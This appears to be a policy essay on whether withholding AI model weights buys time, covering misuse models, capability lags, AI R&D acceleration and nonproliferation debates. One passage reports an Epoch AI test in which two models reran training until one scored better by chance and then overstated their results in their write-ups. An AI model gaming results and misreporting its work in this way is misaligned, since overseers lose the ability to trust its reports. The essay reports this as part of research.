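A longer wait for defenders than for adversaries doesn't by itself justify release, because the capability may be much more useful to adversaries. If release multiplies a group's capability by a usefulness factor *q*, the expected gain after *t* years is *q*e^(−λ*t*). The examples below show the gain after one year.

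| Assumptions | Added to adversaries | Added to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Rates of 0.95 and 0.70, equally useful to both | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Same rates, usefulness of 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Adversaries' rate 2, defenders' rate 0.5, five times as useful to adversaries | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Adversaries' rate 0.2, defenders' rate 1.5, equally useful to both | 0.82 | 0.22 |

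The second row uses Commey's baseline values for usefulness, which nearly remove the defenders' advantage. In the third row, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but still gain more from release.

Commey ranks policies by their benefits minus their harms, accounting for casual misuse and the permanence of release. With the baseline values, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it after 1.72 years. Publishing immediately with safeguards is a close second, followed by controlled access and then release with minimal restrictions. The 1.72-year delay is close to the two-year maximum that the calculation allows, so it shouldn't be read as advice.

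The ranking of release options changes easily with the assumptions. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of 13 assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, defender-first access in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. These shares aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range chosen for each assumption. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones.

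The case for withholding depended more on casual misuse than on the speed of sophisticated adversaries. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% of those in the highest. It was best in 25.3% of combinations with the slowest quarter of adversaries and 12.9% with the fastest. The benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition, mattered about as much as misuse. As they grew, the share of combinations in which controlled access was best fell from 31.5% to 6.5%.

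Safeguards can therefore be worthwhile even though experts can remove them. In the baseline, they deter 62% of casual misuse and make the model 13% less useful to defenders, but nobody has measured either effect. Commey notes that the number of attackers who would act only if a capable model were easy to get is also unmeasured.

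## Do a few months matter for the wider course of AI?

Besides giving selected defenders a chance to deploy protections first, withholding weights gives laboratories more time for safety research and governments more time to write rules. Both tasks usually take longer than the three to seven months by which the best open-weight models trailed on public tests in 2026, so starting them early would help more than a slightly longer delay.

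A few months now cover more progress than they used to. On software tasks, a model four months ahead can now handle jobs that are about twice as long. It is less clear that the leaders will pull further ahead by using their models to speed up their own research. AI already speeds up much of that work, but the lags between public releases had not clearly grown by December 2026.

### How much capability fits into a lag?

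Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. They wrote the study for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. If the leader and the follower both improve at that pace, with the follower *L* months behind, the leader's time horizon is longer by a factor of

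2^(*L*/3.6).

| Lag | Leader's time horizon compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times as long |
| 4 months | 2.2 times |
| 7 months | 3.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |
| 22 months (Marin Snowball's lag) | 69 times |

The doubling time seems fairly certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The factor by which time horizons grow in four months therefore stays between about 2.0 and 2.4. The horizons are much less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the ratio between the leader's horizon and the follower's would not change, because such an error would shift both equally.

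If a model stays a fixed number of months behind the best public models, the gap between their time horizons still grows. The best public models now reach a horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's harder tasks. A model four months behind would reach 12.5 hours, a difference of 14.5 hours. In March 2025, when the horizon was about one hour, the same lag made a difference of about half an hour. If the trend continues for another year, the horizons will be about 272 and 126 hours, a difference of more than three and a half working weeks.

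The follower still lags the leader by only four months on any given task. A 20-hour job is currently within the leader's horizon and beyond the follower's, but the follower's horizon would reach 20 hours in about two and a half months. The leader's advantage grows because more and longer jobs lie between the two horizons, even though the lag on each job stays the same.

These factors describe tasks whose answers software can check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI likewise found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that the faster progress might not extend to other fields. Four months could therefore bring much less than a doubling in work that depends on judgement.

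### Time for safety work and rules

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the industry in September 2026 to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Withholding weights slows the followers but not the leader, so the leader can pause without losing first place. A laboratory that was four months ahead of everyone could pause for four months only once, because doing so would use up its lead.

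No single laboratory has that kind of lead over the others. On cybersecurity, GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview within the same month. To use their joint lead over open-weight models for safety, the closed laboratories would have to agree to pause together. Withholding weights makes such an agreement easier to keep, but the laboratories would still have to reach one.

A joint pause could still matter a great deal if the decisive period is short. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to the September edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026). Four months is more than a quarter of the time between December 2026 and that date. OpenAI also hopes such a system could work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. If it can, a month of safety research near the end of that period would achieve more than a month now.

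METR estimates that Anthropic has recently been improving its models at 1.9 times its earlier rate, so four months now bring as much progress as 7.6 months did before. Safety researchers who still work at their old speed have about half as long to prepare for each new level of capability.

Rules tend to take longer than the few months gained by withholding weights. The US government dropped its January 2025 export rule on model weights before enforcing it, and it had still not published its August 2026 framework two months after showing it to companies. Emergency orders, like the one to Anthropic in June, are faster. If weights are withheld, the government can still use such an order to restrict a capability until someone publishes a model that matches it.

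An article in Lawfare points to a weakness in relying on this. Rules about deployment don't cover what companies do with their models internally, and the most serious future risks might come from there. A lab that withholds a model may avoid those rules altogether while its staff use the model every day.

Developers could also use the time to decide whether to publish the weights later. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers open a model only after a rigorous assessment gives credible evidence that they can control its risks. Developers would have to do these assessments and show the results. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta as doing the opposite in 2025, when it published the weights of its most advanced models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework.

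### Will the leaders pull further ahead?

A lead matters more if it helps the leader get further ahead. In April 2026 Epoch AI's Anson Ho argued that frontier companies can run more of the best models on their own research than followers can, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. Ho thought the effect at the time was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing".

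Evidence of a larger effect came in November, after METR had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that the difference may arise because Anthropic understated its earlier progress or because it tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than others do.

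The effect of such an acceleration on the lag depends on the followers' pace. Suppose an open developer starts four months behind, and the leader then works at 1.9 times the old pace for a year. If the follower doesn't speed up, the gap grows each month by 0.9 months of progress at the old pace, from 4 to 14.8 by the end of the year. The leader covered that distance in 7.8 months (14.8/1.9), but the follower would need 14.8.

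| Follower's pace (old pace = 1) | Standing lag after a year | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's level that day |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.8 months | 14.8 months |
| 1.4 | 5.3 months | 7.1 months |
| 1.9 | 2.1 months | 2.1 months |

METR dates Anthropic's faster pace from October 2025. Fourteen months later, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the public frontier, according to Raschka's figures. That gap is closest to the bottom row. Open developers have apparently sped up too, perhaps because they can buy access to many of the same agents.

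But the public lag may miss much of the effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. If so, the leaders could be extending their lead in private while the gap between public releases stays the same.

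In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers had also changed what they delegated, so better models may explain only part of the rise.

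OpenAI also asked 101 people what access to agents was worth to them. The median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. This roughly estimates the value of a lead, but it is probably too high, because a follower could still use agents that are a few months older.

A test of a whole research project gave much worse results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better post-training method, giving each model 3,000 hours of chip time. Epoch AI compared their results with the gain from a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method.

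Sol apparently copied older methods and achieved 35% of the gain on a generous reading, or 15% after allowing for its slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models probably had the human method in their training data but still failed to match it, so models also had trouble carrying out an idea. Owen and Bye nevertheless call recent progress exceptionally fast.

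The results from OpenAI and Epoch AI are compatible because OpenAI's staff choose tasks that suit the agents and check their output, whereas Epoch AI left its agents to run the project alone. Help with tasks speeds up a laboratory, but followers can get much of the same help from models on sale. Followers would face a bigger danger if agents found new methods inside one company, with nothing public to copy. This may have begun, since OpenAI's staff credited people with the ideas they were asked about behind GPT-6 Astra but said that its coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra.

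It is uncertain whether the process would feed on itself. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides it into three steps: better models do more research work, this work adds to total research effort, and the added effort produces better models. METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic. Davidson thinks a twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of compute would stop the process almost at once, but a shortage could still arise later.

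If compute becomes the limit, access to chips will protect the lead more than withholding weights will. Publishing a laboratory's best internal model would give every follower a better research agent straight away, but most couldn't afford to run thousands of copies, so withholding the weights matters most against the few that could.

### What the wait costs outsiders

METR's study also shows how much evidence outsiders can lose when a company controls it. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so the argument for withholding weights was also used to withhold evidence about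 risk.

Published weights would have let many more people examine a finished model's internal workings, but they would not have filled that gap, because METR was studying how quickly Anthropic develops models. Embedded evaluators can examine things that weights don't reveal, but they are few and work on the company's terms.

Withholding weights also concentrates power, though perhaps less than unequal access to compute does. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have stronger models than the public and also use something like 10,000 times as much compute to run them. Even if that figure is a loose guess, publishing weights would give the public equally strong models but leave most of the compute gap.

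The economic cost is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute, so they use open-source software as a proxy, citing one study's projection that it will add about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. A four-month wait would only postpone any similar gain from AI, part of which closed services already provide, so it would cost far less than a permanent restriction.

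### Nonproliferation or preparation?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other malicious groups, much as governments try to do with nuclear material. Under their plan, as Toner summarises it in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, governments would track advanced chips, developers would secure the weights of models that people could misuse, and technical safeguards would make those models less helpful to attackers.

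The case for such a plan is that advanced models could make mass-casualty attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that one success could kill thousands or millions. If so, access has to stay closed indefinitely, and a few months of delay would be close to failure because the attack could happen later.

Toner accepts the danger but thinks the plan would fail and would damage freedom. Her argument depends on the difference between the frontier and a fixed level of capability. Training the best model in the world gets more expensive over time, so governments can watch the few companies that can afford it. But it gets cheaper to reach a fixed level, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox. Chip controls can limit who builds clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop somebody from putting eight in a basement.

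Nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but they were somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. AI controls lack this advantage. Toner imagines a world in which a bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with enough soil to extract it from.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limiting who gets AI becomes less feasible as more developers appear, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They recommend also reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread.

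Toner calls the time available for this the adaptation buffer. It runs from the point when people can clearly see that a capability is coming until it becomes widely available. Toner's own measures for enlarging it include keeping frontier models private for a while, so withholding has a place in the plan. Forecasting can enlarge it from the other end:

buffer = warning before the first frontier model + lag until open models match it.

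Suppose a government worries about AI that can complete a 100-hour project. If the frontier's horizon is 27 hours today and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 100 hours in 3.6 × log₂(100/27) months, or about 6.8, and open models would follow four months later. A government that acts on this forecast has almost 11 months before open models reach that level, while one that waits for the frontier launch has four. But the forecast is rough. If the estimate of today's horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, both dates would move by more than four months, which is longer than the lag.

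The length of the buffer limits which defences can be put in place during it. Toner suggests educating the operators of critical infrastructure, building frontier models into defensive software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment, but stresses that these are rough ideas from a non-expert. Some of these measures could make a real difference within 11 months. Toner also lists a universal flu vaccine, which would almost certainly take longer, so governments would have to start work on it before any model made it urgent.

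Supporters of nonproliferation can fairly reply that the buffer may be too short. Toner wrote that a capability often took only a couple of years to move from a world-class cluster to a high-end gaming chip. By 2026, the lag on general tests was more like six to twelve months. Toner concedes that AI-aided attacks could cause huge damage if the buffer is short or the defences are hard to build, and that a new technique could suddenly make already published models better at hacking. But a shorter buffer also makes an indefinite ban harder to enforce, because the banned capability reaches ordinary computers sooner.

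Another objection is that defenders can always use the newest models against attackers with older ones. Toner agrees that this works in some cases, but only as part of the preparation. A reader of her post added that "automation isn't automatic", because somebody has to put the better model to work before the attack. The International Center for Law & Economics similarly expects hardened, well-monitored systems to matter more than keeping chips from adversaries.

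For misuse, the evidence favours preparation over a permanent ban, and withholding weights gives some time to prepare. The evidence doesn't settle what to do about AI systems that escape human control. Toner excludes that risk from the argument because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

### If only narrow tools are legal

Suppose a group of countries allowed narrow tools, such as programs that predict protein shapes, but banned general agents, which can plan and act across many kinds of work. Withholding weights could give them time to set up the ban, but only for agents stronger than those already public. If the ban covered agents at the level of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the countries would have to keep policing a fixed level of capability, whereas a ban on much stronger agents would apply to frontier development, which still uses large, visible data centres.

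The ban would have to cover agents that companies use internally as well as those they sell, and it would have to deal with developers in other countries. The table covers the case where the banned frontier stands still and an outside developer starts four months behind it. The second column keeps the 3.6-month doubling time. The third doubles it to 7.2 months, since the outsider would no longer have stronger new models to copy or learn from.

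| Time since the ban | Outsider's time horizon at the current pace | At half the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 times the banned frontier | 0.5 times |
| 4 months | Equal | 0.7 times |
| 12 months | 4.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 24 months | 47 times | 4.7 times |

A ban that covers only some frontier developers mostly changes who builds the strongest agents. Even at half the pace, a developer outside the ban takes the lead after eight months, although past lags can't show whether it would keep going without a leader to follow. The delay then has value only if the countries behind the ban use it to bring other countries into an agreement or to prepare for agents they don't control.

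Under an agreement, governments would need a way to check that nobody was secretly training a banned model. Toner thinks features built into chips might help verify a deal between the United States and China but need much more technical work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang instead propose deterrence, in which states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance with cyberattacks or even strikes on its data centres. Either approach might work against a huge training run but would do little about a criminal group running downloaded weights on rented machines.

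Preparing for outside agents would be harder than under Toner's plan, because defenders could not legally use general agents better than the attackers'. By the time the outside agents arrived, defenders would need to be using narrow tools that could find software flaws and detect outbreaks. They would also need protections that don't depend on AI, such as DNA screening, spare equipment and tested plans for restoring essential services.

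The countries would also have to decide whether anyone could still build general agents for safety research. Under a complete ban, OpenAI could not use automated researchers to work on alignment, as it hopes to, and few people would have experience with the systems being built elsewhere. Exempting a few secure laboratories would preserve that experience, but it would also leave a few organizations in control of powerful agents and create new weights that could be stolen.
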